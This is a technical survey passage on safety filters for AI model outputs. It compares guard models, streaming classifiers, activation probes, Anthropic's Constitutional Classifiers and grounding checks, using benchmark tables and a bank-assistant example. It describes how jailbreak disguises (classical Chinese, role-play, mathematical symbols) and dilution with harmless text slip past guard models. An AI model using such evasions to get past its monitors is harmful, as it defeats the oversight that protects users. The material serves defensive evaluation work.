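| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 84.5 | 45.2 | 67.9 | 89.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
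| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 63.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 60.4 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 86.3 | 70.8 | 49.9 | 62.3 |

A guard model's size and age don't predict its ranking. The smallest Qwen3Guard has a twentieth of Llama Guard 4's parameters but scores 12 points higher, and Llama Guard 4 scores slightly lower than its predecessor. Training data and policy probably matter more. Llama Guard 4 is close to the best models on HarmBench but 28 points behind them on SafeRLHF, which suggests that the two test sets define harmful output differently.

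Small differences in the table mean little, because the same model can score very differently in different papers. On WildGuardTest responses, ShieldGemma's F1 is 49.9 in this table, 44.6 in tests by Choi and colleagues, and 77.8 in tests by Nandwana and colleagues, who list the model with 7 billion parameters. Differences in the template, the threshold and how each team extracted the verdict may all contribute to this spread.

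F1 on these sets also favors models that flag a lot, because violating responses are common there. Chen and colleagues report results for the larger Qwen3Guard on prompts and responses together, in texts of about 250 words. Strict mode caught 87.9% of the violating texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the acceptable ones. Loose mode caught 56.5% and wrongly flagged 3.6%. Recall divided by the false positive rate is 5.8 for strict mode and 15.6 for loose. If the bank got the same rates, loose mode would give it 2.7 times as many correct flags per false alarm, even though its average F1 on responses is lower (82.3). The bank might still prefer strict mode if a missed violation is much worse than a false alarm.

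On the same 250-word texts, gpt-oss-safeguard, which isn't in the table, caught 83.7% and wrongly flagged 18.9%, so reading a policy and reasoning about it gave no clear advantage on ordinary short texts. YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model with 8 billion parameters, caught 83.0% and wrongly flagged 10.6%, which is slightly better than strict Qwen3Guard by the same ratio.

### Threats that appear after training

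Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a guard model in use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, as six new threats got past it between April and June 2026. Three disguised familiar harmful requests in classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical symbols. The other three were kinds of content the model had never learned to flag. For each threat, the team generated about 4,000 training examples, retrained the 1.7-billion-parameter model and deployed the new version. The table lists the threats in the order the team dealt with them, with F1 scores for three other guard models and for Sangfor's model just before and just after the relevant retraining.

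| New threat | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | Sangfor, before | Sangfor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 59.5 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Territorial misinformation | 0.9 | 21.2 | 10.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation causing physical harm | 66.7 | 55.4 | 88.8 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 28.8 | 63.2 | 84.2 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 68.3 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
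| Mathematical symbols | 52.2 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The figures are weaker evidence about output filters because they don't separate prompts from responses, and many of the threats are ways of phrasing a request. They still show how little one round of training helped with later threats. On gambling, Sangfor's model scored 52.4 at the start, 60.0 after three rounds of training on other threats, and 98.6 after a round on gambling. The other models' low scores on territorial misinformation aren't surprising, because that category reflects Chinese rules and those models were using their own policies.

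The comparison favours Sangfor, since the team picked threats that its own model had missed and took the test sets from the traffic that the model handles. The team therefore also reproduced three published attacks, one for each disguise. The final version scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on these attacks without having trained on them. The model's scores on general test sets hardly changed over the six rounds.

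The role-play scores also show that a model can have a respectable F1 while flagging most acceptable texts. The original model had an F1 of 84.1 on role-play but flagged 66.9% of the acceptable texts. The test set had about two violating texts for every acceptable one, so the false alarms had little effect on F1.

Sangfor uses embedding distance to find gaps in the classifier's training data. The system computes each new conversation's average cosine distance to its ten nearest training examples, and keeps the conversation if that distance is above the 99th percentile of the same measure within the training set. When at least 30 of these conversations form a cluster, staff decide whether the cluster represents a new kind of harm. AdaptiveGuard, a rival system that updates itself when inputs look unusual, never reacted to the two kinds of misinformation, because the texts look ordinary.

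### Specialist subjects

Harmful financial advice can also look ordinary. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user may be asking for help misleading investors.

The team collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. Other models wrote the responses, and three language models labelled both. The resulting test set has 2,275 items, some of which are prompts without responses. Authors with banking experience checked the financial labels and agreed almost perfectly with the models' labels for responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.98). Nobody with comparable expertise checked the medical and legal labels. The table compares F1 on these specialist responses with the average F1 on the five public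 response sets.

| Model | Public sets | Finance | Medicine | Law | All specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 78.5 | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 65.3 | 91.8 | 78.0 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.8 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 84.2 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 | 77.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 58.0 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Azure | 30.7 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

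Llama Guard 3 is 12 points behind WildGuard on the public sets but almost 7 points ahead on specialist responses. A bank that chose between them by the public averages would pick the weaker one for its own subject. The moderation services caught almost nothing, perhaps because they target abuse and other obvious harms. One of the study's categories is unqualified professional advice, which a service with no such category isn't designed to flag.

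ExpGuard, the team's own model, has the best specialist score, but its training on specialist examples explains little of its performance on responses. When the team retrained the model without those examples, F1 fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on specialist prompts but only from 92.7 to 92.0 on specialist responses. The small drop on responses may be because the same two models wrote the responses for both training and testing, one answering the harmful prompts and the other refusing. A classifier can then do well by recognising refusals, without having learned much about finance. Real violations at the bank would more often be confident answers to innocent questions, so the bank should test candidates on those as well.

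### Long inputs

Most guard models are trained on short texts, but an operator may want to check a long report, or a short answer together with the conversation before it. To test the effect of length, Chen and colleagues surrounded labelled prompts and responses from 17 test sets with harmless Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of violating texts, prompts and responses combined, that eight of the guard settings still caught.

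| Model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 83.0 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 32.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 56.5 | 44.5 | 39.3 | 10.3 |
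| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |

WildGuard, which ranks near the top for finished responses, missed most violations at 4,096 words. Llama Guard 4 lost more than half its recall by 1,024 words, a length an ordinary detailed answer can reach. The gpt-oss-safeguard model degraded least as length increased, but at the longest length tested, 6.5% of its outputs contained no verdict the program could read, compared with 39.7% for WildGuard. The operator has to decide in advance whether an unreadable verdict blocks the response or lets it through.

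Length itself accounts for less of the drop in recall than dilution by harmless text. As the text grew longer, average recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1% when the researchers filled the space with Wikipedia text, but from 85.4% to 67.5% when they filled it with copies of the violating passage. For responses alone, the guards detected 83.5% of violations that made up at least half of the text and 33.6% of those that made up less than 0.5%. In six of the models, attention on the violating passage (the weight the model gives it when computing the verdict) fell by a factor of three to five over the range of lengths, and the margin between "unsafe" and "safe" shrank with it.

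The simplest remedy is to cut the text into pieces of between 64 and 512 words, check each one and flag the whole text if any piece is flagged. On long responses built from Qwen3Guard's test set, a version that chose the piece size according to length raised the average F1 of six guard models from 51.8 to 78.5. Strict Qwen3Guard gained nothing, and PolyGuard lost half a point. Checking pieces takes more computation, and the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of pieces. A violation spread over several pieces may also look harmless in each one.

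The bank's answers are short enough to avoid most of this problem, as long as the template doesn't add too much text around them. If the bank added its full terms and conditions to the template, a violating sentence would be a tiny part of the input, and the filter would probably miss it more often.

### What a policy change costs

Dropping a category or making the filter stricter is easy under every design, but adding or redefining a category is harder. To stop enforcing a category, the operator can ignore the encoder's output for it, ignore a guard model's verdicts that name it, or delete its paragraph from a written policy. To make the filter stricter overall, the operator can lower the threshold or, with Qwen3Guard, change the mode.

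Suppose the bank decides that its assistant must no longer help customers to gamble. With an encoder, it has to collect and label examples, add an output for gambling and retrain. If the encoder belongs to a moderation service, the bank can't do this itself and has to wait for the vendor or run a second filter. With a fixed-list guard model, the bank can retrain if the model is open. Ming and colleagues report the work involved at Sangfor, where staff needed 40 to 90 hours to deal with a new threat by hand. The automated system takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, and uses eight high-end processors for training. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The one it failed on was an attack in a language for which the models that write its training data were too weak.

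The choice of examples affects the result more than their number. For gambling, every acceptable example was also about gambling, such as advice on how to avoid it, so that the model couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. The system also kept every example that the current model got wrong or was unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. Recall rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. With only the difficult examples, the false positive rate was 8.8%.

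A model that takes the policy as input at run time should avoid all this, since the bank would only need to add a paragraph about gambling. The clearest test comes from Roblox, whose policy has 25 categories, including unusual ones such as directing users to other platforms. Nandwana and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to follow whatever list of categories it receives. On responses labelled under Roblox's policy, it reached an F1 of 79.6, compared with 66.3 for GPT-4o, 15.1 for WildGuard and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. The team says the model does this "without requiring any task-specific tuning".

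The team's own results contradict that claim. About 174,000 of the 384,000 training examples were synthetic conversations that language models generated from Roblox's policy. Without them, F1 fell to 20.3 on the Roblox responses. It fell much less on other sets (from 80.6 to 68.3 on WildGuardTest responses). The model had the list of categories in both cases, so most of its success came from training on the policy in advance. GPT-4o scored much higher than 20.3 without such training, which suggests that larger general models are better at applying a policy they haven't seen. These results cover one policy and one small model, so they don't establish how well gpt-oss-safeguard would handle the bank's rules.

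Checking a response also takes time. The Roblox model took about 870 milliseconds to judge a 770-token input, and a longer policy or written reasoning would add to that. Every design also needs fresh test data after a change, because editing a policy can alter verdicts on subjects the edit didn't cover. Roblox had three policy experts label each of its 2,872 test pairs and accepted a label when two agreed. The bank could start with a few hundred of its own responses, including plenty of acceptable answers about gambling.

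## Filtering while the response is being written

A filter that checks only finished responses either delays the answer or acts after the customer has read it. Kavumba and colleagues measured 99.2 milliseconds per token for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. At that speed, if the filter held back a 300-token answer until it was complete, the customer would wait about 30 seconds to see any of it.

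A streaming filter, which scores the response as it grows, can use embedding distance, as a method called DIESEL does, or a trained classifier.

### Scoring every token

The classifier is usually a language model with an extra output that converts its internal numbers for the latest token into a risk score between 0 and 1. It stores its intermediate results, so it can process each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. The score after the 50th token of the response is based on the prompt and those 50 tokens.

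To train it, developers need a label for every prefix (the part of the response up to a given token), but most datasets label only whole responses. The simplest solution is to give every prefix the label of its whole response, though this produces bad scores for prefixes. Suppose two of the bank's answers begin "There are several things you could do with your savings." One goes on to compare savings accounts, and the other tells the customer to buy shares in a named company. The shared opening is labeled acceptable in one example and violating in the other, so the classifier learns to score it at about 0.5, even though nothing in it breaks the policy. If most of the training answers with that opening were violating, the filter would stop acceptable answers at the first sentence.

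Another solution is to mark the point where each response first breaks the policy. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Alibaba's guard model, learns to treat every prefix before that point as safe and every later one as unsafe or controversial. These labels are expensive to produce, and they refer to token positions, so developers can't directly reuse them for a model that splits text into different tokens. A filter trained this way may also react late, giving a low score after "To build a bomb, first you must" because the response doesn't yet contain anything harmful.

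### Waiting for more than one high score

A streaming filter makes hundreds of decisions about one response, and a single false alarm cuts the response off. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of a false flag, the filter would interrupt about 3% of acceptable 300-token answers. If the filter needed two flags in a row before stopping, it would interrupt about 0.0003%. Scores for neighbouring tokens are not independent, so requiring two flags helps less than this in practice, but it still prevents an isolated false flag from ending a response. Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard (Kavumba et al.) both use this rule.

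Anthropic's latest system averages the scores instead. In training, Cunningham and colleagues take the mean raw score of the last 16 tokens. If 15 of them have a raw score of −4 and one has 8, the mean is −3.25, which gives a risk score of 0.04. On its own, the unusual token would have a risk score above 0.999. Averaging also delays correct flags. If the raw score jumps from −4 to 4 and stays there, the mean takes eight tokens to reach zero, where the risk score is 0.5. The running system uses an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

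### StreamGuard's forecast

StreamGuard estimates how harmful the finished response is likely to be, given the prompt and the text so far:

risk(prompt, prefix) = average of J(prompt, prefix + continuation) over likely continuations,

where J is a judge model's score for the completed response, from 0 to 1.

Computing this average over every possible continuation is infeasible, so StreamGuard's training uses 16 sampled continuations for each prefix. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models write four each. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, scores each completed response, and the mean of the 16 scores becomes the training target. For the last token, the target is instead the dataset's own label for the whole response. After the bank's opening about savings, perhaps 4 of the 16 continuations would recommend a named share. If Qwen3Guard scored those 1 and the others 0, the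 target would be 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25. After "The best thing you can do is buy shares in", perhaps 15 of the 16 would name one, and the target would be 0.94. StreamGuard could then flag the answer before the company's name appeared.

StreamGuard samples continuations only in training. In use, it reads the prefix and returns a score. The training targets are attached to pieces of text rather than to token positions, so other models can learn from them too. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, trained on targets produced for Llama, reached an average F1 of 81.3 on responses, compared with 80.2 for the Llama version of the same size. Sampling sixteen continuations per prefix takes a lot of computation, but the largest model reached the same average F1 when only about every eighth token was labelled.

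In the datasets the team used to train StreamGuard, violating responses occur only after harmful prompts, so the team sampled continuations only for those prompts. StreamGuard has therefore had little training in recognizing when an answer to an innocent question goes wrong, which matters to the bank.

### How much accuracy streaming costs

For the tests, a program fed existing responses to StreamGuard one token at a time and counted a response as flagged after two consecutive scores above 0.5. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 81.9 across six response sets. On the same sets, Qwen3Guard scored 83.6 with the full text and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 80.4, so streaming lowered that family's score by about 3 points. StreamGuard matched the full-text filter on BeaverTails and fell furthest behind on HarmBench (83.3 against 87.2). StreamGuard's training helped its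 scores, because it included the official training data for three of the six test sets and the full-text Qwen3Guard's verdicts.

The team also measured when the filters react, using 813 violating responses, each labeled with the sentence where the violation begins. A flag counts as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence. The table's last column gives the false positive rate on XSTest, which contains acceptable responses that share vocabulary with harmful ones.

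| Filter | Average F1 on responses | On time | Late | Missed | False positives, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B), strict | 80.4 | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard (8B) | 81.9 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard (1B) | 80.2 | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| StreamGuard (8B), target is the highest of the 16 scores | 79.0 | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard (8B), target is the lowest of the 16 scores | 80.9 | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

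The last two rows show that StreamGuard catches more violations but also flags more acceptable text when its target is the highest score, because it learns to react to the worst likely continuation.

The timing figures overstate StreamGuard's performance. In 91% of the responses the marked sentence is the first one, so the test hardly covers responses that become harmful several paragraphs in. A flag at the end of the marked sentence counts as on time, although the user may have read the whole sentence by then. StreamGuard also receives the prompt, so it could do well partly by recognising harmful prompts, as the filter that Lenin and colleagues tested did.

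A streaming filter must also keep pace with the model it checks. If the filter takes r milliseconds to score a token and the model takes g milliseconds to write one, about ⌈r ÷ g⌉ − 1 further tokens reach the user before the filter decides (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up). The largest StreamGuard takes 9.5 milliseconds per token and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes 9.8, so no further tokens reach the user. With a filter that took 25 milliseconds, two would. The largest StreamGuard is also fast enough for a 70-billion-parameter model, but pairing it with the smaller Llama means running two models of the same size. The 1-billion-parameter versions of StreamGuard take less than 4 milliseconds per token.

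### Probes on the model's own activations

A probe avoids the need for a second model by reusing the generating model's activations, which contain information about the prompt and the response so far. The simplest kind computes a risk score from the activations using a learned weight for each one, just as a classifier can from an encoder's output. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

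The operator has to train a new probe for each model and needs access to the model's activations, whereas StreamGuard needs only the text. The bank can't use a probe with its rented model, although the company that runs the model could.

*PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a probe that takes activations from several layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. It comes in three versions. The simplest scores each token's activations alone. The second adds moving averages over shorter and longer stretches of the preceding text, and the third uses a small recurrent network, which carries a running summary from one token to the next. All three return probabilities for several risk categories, and the operator can set a separate threshold for each category.

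To train the probe, Alibaba divides each response into segments with their own labels. The probe learns from a few positions near the end of each segment, when its content is clear. This avoids giving a harmless opening the label of the whole response, and takes less work than labelling every token.

The table compares PGuard, attached to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with separate guard models. F1 is the average over eight sets of labelled responses, which differ from the sets used for StreamGuard. The next column shows the average false positive rate on responses to harmless prompts that look harmful, and the last shows the average flag rate on two sets of ordinary responses.

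| Filter | F1 on responses | Flags on harmless responses to alarming prompts | Flags on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.1 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), full text | 86.6 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| PGuard, recurrent network | 86.0 | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| PGuard, moving averages | 83.3 | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 83.0 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| PGuard, each token alone | 79.5 | 6.4% | 2.8% |

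The recurrent version nearly matches the full-text Qwen3Guard on F1, but it flags almost three times as many harmless responses to alarming prompts. It wrongly flags 0.24% of ordinary responses from Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, and 4.7% from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Even at 0.24%, the bank would get about 2,400 false alarms per million acceptable responses, more than twice the number of violating responses in the earlier example. The best version depends on the model. On the older Qwen3-8B, the moving averages scored higher than the recurrent network, with an F1 of 85.8 compared with 84.5.

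Carrying information between tokens makes the scores steadier. In one test set, about 93% of the responses that PGuard flagged had at least 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5 when the probe used moving averages, compared with 60–69% when it scored each token alone. With moving averages, an operator could therefore require several high scores in a row and lose fewer genuine flags.

Of the violating responses PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their tokens. This could mean that most of these responses are harmful from the start, or that the probe relies on the prompt, which also affects the activations.

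PGuard adds little computation. On a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, it reduced output speed by 0.8% to 2.3%, depending on the version and input length. *PGuard* estimates that a second large guard model can raise the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times that of the unprotected model. Before Alibaba optimised the software, PGuard slowed one of the models by as much as 5.3%, partly because the processor had to wait for scores. The optimised version updates its running summary at every token but can compute a score less often, for example every tenth token.

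### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues wrote the policy for their 2025 filters as a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and responses for each kind, and the team adds translations, paraphrases and known attacks. The team then trains two Claude models as classifiers on these examples. One judges the prompt, and the other scores the response at every token and stops the response when a score passes a threshold. To change the policy, the team edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains both classifiers.

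The response classifier learns to predict the label of the whole response from every prefix, which gives harmless openings misleading scores. To reduce this problem, the team first trains the score at each token, then gradually shifts to training the highest score so far, because starting with the highest score can be unstable. After the shift, an early spike in an acceptable response counts as an error at every later token, so the classifier learns to give a high score only when it is confident. Using the highest score also matches how the filter works in use, since it can't take back a decision to stop.

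The team's first version put security ahead of convenience and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The second had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%, but its policy covered only chemical weapons. When the team used the same method for a policy that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, so even a modestly broader policy can be much more disruptive.

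The software that stops the stream needs testing as well. During the trial of the first version, an error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the system in three steps, which together greatly reduced the compute it needs. They first replaced the two classifiers with the joint classifier described earlier, which increased the compute. Then they put a smaller classifier in front of it, so the larger one checked only about 10% of the traffic. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe. The table gives the compute each system adds, relative to the 2025 design, and the share of production traffic it refuses.

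| System | Added compute (2025 design = 100) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and response together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the final system, a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every response and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those cases is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In tests on an earlier Claude model, the errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the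 classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block responses on its own.

A harmful response can have a harmless opening, so the team trains the probe by multiplying the error at each token by a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged raw score. If an opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 4, the passage gets e⁸, or about 3,000, times as much weight. The "harmful" label on the whole response therefore barely raises the opening's score. High-scoring tokens in an acceptable response also get a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

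Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic and that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The comparison within the 2026 paper shows a smaller fall of just under a third, from 0.073% for the 2025 design to 0.050% for the final system. The 87% figure compares results from two papers with different thresholds and traffic, so the smaller reduction is probably the better guide to what the new architecture achieved. The reduction in compute is much larger and appears in both comparisons. In Anthropic's tests, both generations of classifiers made it much harder to extract detailed harmful answers, though attackers still found some weaknesses.

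### Filters in the models released in 2026

Anthropic has since extended this kind of filter to computer security. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Claude Opus 5 (released in July 2026) uses a probe on all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a trained classifier. OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage checks for sensitive topics, such as biology, while theirs checks for attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

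According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 1, 2026), the model's classifiers will continue to block some benign and borderline uses. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at attacking computer systems. The classifiers produce fewer false positives than Claude Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. According to an announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about biology or computer security, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user can see the switch.

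In a later commentary, *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz says Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's. Part of this difference probably comes from a more permissive policy, which lets all Opus 5 users search source code for vulnerabilities. A lower flag rate is evidence of a more accurate filter only if the policy and the traffic have stayed the same.

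## Checking responses against retrieved texts

The filters described so far don't check responses against the bank's terms, so none of them would detect that the bank's assistant has given the early-closure charge as £25 instead of £35. A grounding check catches the error by retrieving the passage about the charge from the terms and comparing the answer with it.

Retrieval can also help a classifier apply a policy. In retrieval-augmented classification, a program looks up labelled examples or paragraphs of the policy and adds them to the classifier's prompt. These show the classifier what the policy allows and forbids, whereas the text retrieved for a grounding check is evidence about the facts. In both cases, an embedding search often finds the text, but another model judges the response.

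Many assistants already receive retrieved passages with each question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), but they still add things that aren't in the passages. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites tests from October 2026 by the company Vectara, in which models summarised a supplied text. Hallucination rates ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Newer models aren't reliably better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

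### From an answer to a verdict

*Deepchecks* (2026), which describes a commercial evaluation tool, sets out the usual steps. The program splits the answer into factual statements, retrieves the passages most relevant to each statement, computes an entailment score for each, and combines these into a single score for the whole answer.

A passage entails a claim if the claim has to be true whenever the passage is. An entailment model takes both as input and typically returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A grounding check treats the last two outcomes the same way, because the passage doesn't support the claim in either case.

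Suppose the assistant writes: "You can close your savings account whenever you like. It costs £25 if you do so in the first year, and you'll get your money the same day." The table shows a possible check of this reply, with invented probabilities.

| Claim | Closest passage in the bank's terms | Probability of entailment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer can close the savings account at any time. | You may close the account at any time. | 0.98 | Supported |
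| Closing the savings account in the first year costs £25. | If you close the account within 12 months of opening it, we charge £35. | 0.01 | Unsupported (contradicted) |
| The bank pays out the money on the day of closure. | We pay interest on the last working day of each month. | 0.03 | Unsupported (left open) |

If the assistant had written £35, the search would have found the same passage and the entailment model would have passed the claim. Changing one number in a claim barely changes its embedding, so the search can find the relevant passage without being able to determine whether it supports the claim.

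The third claim may well be true. The bank's rule on same-day payment could be in a leaflet that nobody added to the collection, or in a passage that the search missed. Any gap in the supplied texts can therefore cause a false alarm.

After splitting an answer into claims, a program can't check a claim such as "It costs £25 if you do so in the first year" until it has replaced "it" and "do so" with what they refer to. A simpler method is to treat each sentence as one claim. Google's grounding service does this, according to the Chinese edition of Google Cloud's documentation, *使用 RAG 檢查接地*. In its example, a sentence names Google's founders correctly but says they founded it in 1975, and the wrong date makes the whole sentence ungrounded.

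Whether the check catches a mistake depends on how the program combines the scores as well as how it computes them. If nine claims in an answer are supported and one is wrong, the supported fraction is 0.9, so a threshold of 0.7 lets the wrong claim through. For answers about charges and interest rates, the bank should flag an answer if even one claim fails the check.

### The right number in the wrong place

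Checking that every number in the answer also appears in the source can't replace the entailment model. It would catch the £25, but it would miss the error in a banking example from AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. In the source, 23.99% is the charge for paying a credit card bill late, but the answer gives it as the card's transaction charge.

Checking whether a value appears in the conversation misses many made-up values. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined agents that fill in values, such as dates or names, when they call a tool. In two test sets, 51.1% and 56.7% of the made-up values appeared somewhere in the conversation. Checking for a match gave a ROC-AUC of 0.67 and 0.73 on the two sets, compared with 0.97 and 0.93 for the paper's trained detector.

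Comparing the numbers in an answer with those in its source can also reject supported claims, for example when the source has "a dozen" and the answer has "12". Hobbs and Hinson added a number-comparison rule to a checker that already used three models. The rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, about 0.5% of each kind, so it was about as likely to reject a supported claim as an unsupported one.

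### Small checkers and large ones

The checking model can be a small encoder, a language model trained as a checker, or a general language model with instructions. *GSAR* (2026) summarises several existing tools. Vectara's HHEM is a fine-tuned classifier that compares an answer with its source and labels it as hallucinated or not. RAGAS, an open-source framework, has a general model judge whether the source supports each statement, and reports the fraction supported. TruLens has a general model return a score.

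Small encoders are fast, but many can read only a short text at a time. In *ORION Grounded in Context*, Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025) retrieve a few passages for each claim, so that an encoder limited to 512 tokens can check answers against long documents. They work for Deepchecks, which developed the method, and report an F1 of 0.83 for finding responses with unsupported claims in RAGTruth, a public collection of answers from RAG systems. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned encoders were about as accurate as GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and took a small fraction of the time.

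That result depends on training the encoder for the task. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) compared HHEM, which has 110 million parameters, with Lynx, a checker with 8 billion, on seven test sets using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Lynx averaged 77.3 and HHEM 57.6. On FinanceBench, the test set closest to the bank's subject, Lynx scored 74.3 and HHEM 40.9. But on RAGTruth HHEM scored higher, with 73.7 to Lynx's 60.3, so the bank can't choose a checker by its size or average score.

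*MAM-AI* (2026) presents a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers used a larger version of Lynx, with 70 billion parameters, to look for hallucinations in 2,989 answers. Lynx caught nearly all the hallucinations, but its precision was between 0.36 and 0.57, depending on the version of the assistant, because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. In preliminary tests, gpt-oss-120b, a general model given instructions for the task, had made the same mistake. The developers had GPT-5 reread every flagged answer and count only contradictions and unsupported additions. If the bank's assistant replies that it can't find a charge in the terms, there is no claim to check, and the program should recognise such answers before they reach the checker.

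### How accurate the best checkers are

The standard benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of supported claims that a checker passes and the percentage of unsupported claims that it flags. Guessing gives 50%. The table combines scores that Hobbs and Hinson took from the public leaderboard in November 2026 with older scores from *HalluGuard* (2025). AggreFact-CNN contains summaries of full-length news articles.

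| Checker | Type | Average of 11 sets | AggreFact-CNN | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5 | 76.5 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model (27B) | 79.5 | 67.6 | 90.5 |
| Clef | Decision model (27B) | 79.0 | 67.3 | 87.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 78.7 | 67.2 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 77.6 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained checker | 77.4 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
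| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 77.2 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | Guard model | 76.5 | 67.0 | 82.2 |

A decision model answers a question by choosing from a fixed list and giving a probability, without writing any text. These models now hold the top places on the leaderboard, but the best is only two points ahead of MiniCheck-7B. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, put a 95% interval of about two points around its average score, so most of the differences between the systems' averages are too small to be meaningful. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, all the leading systems score about 60.

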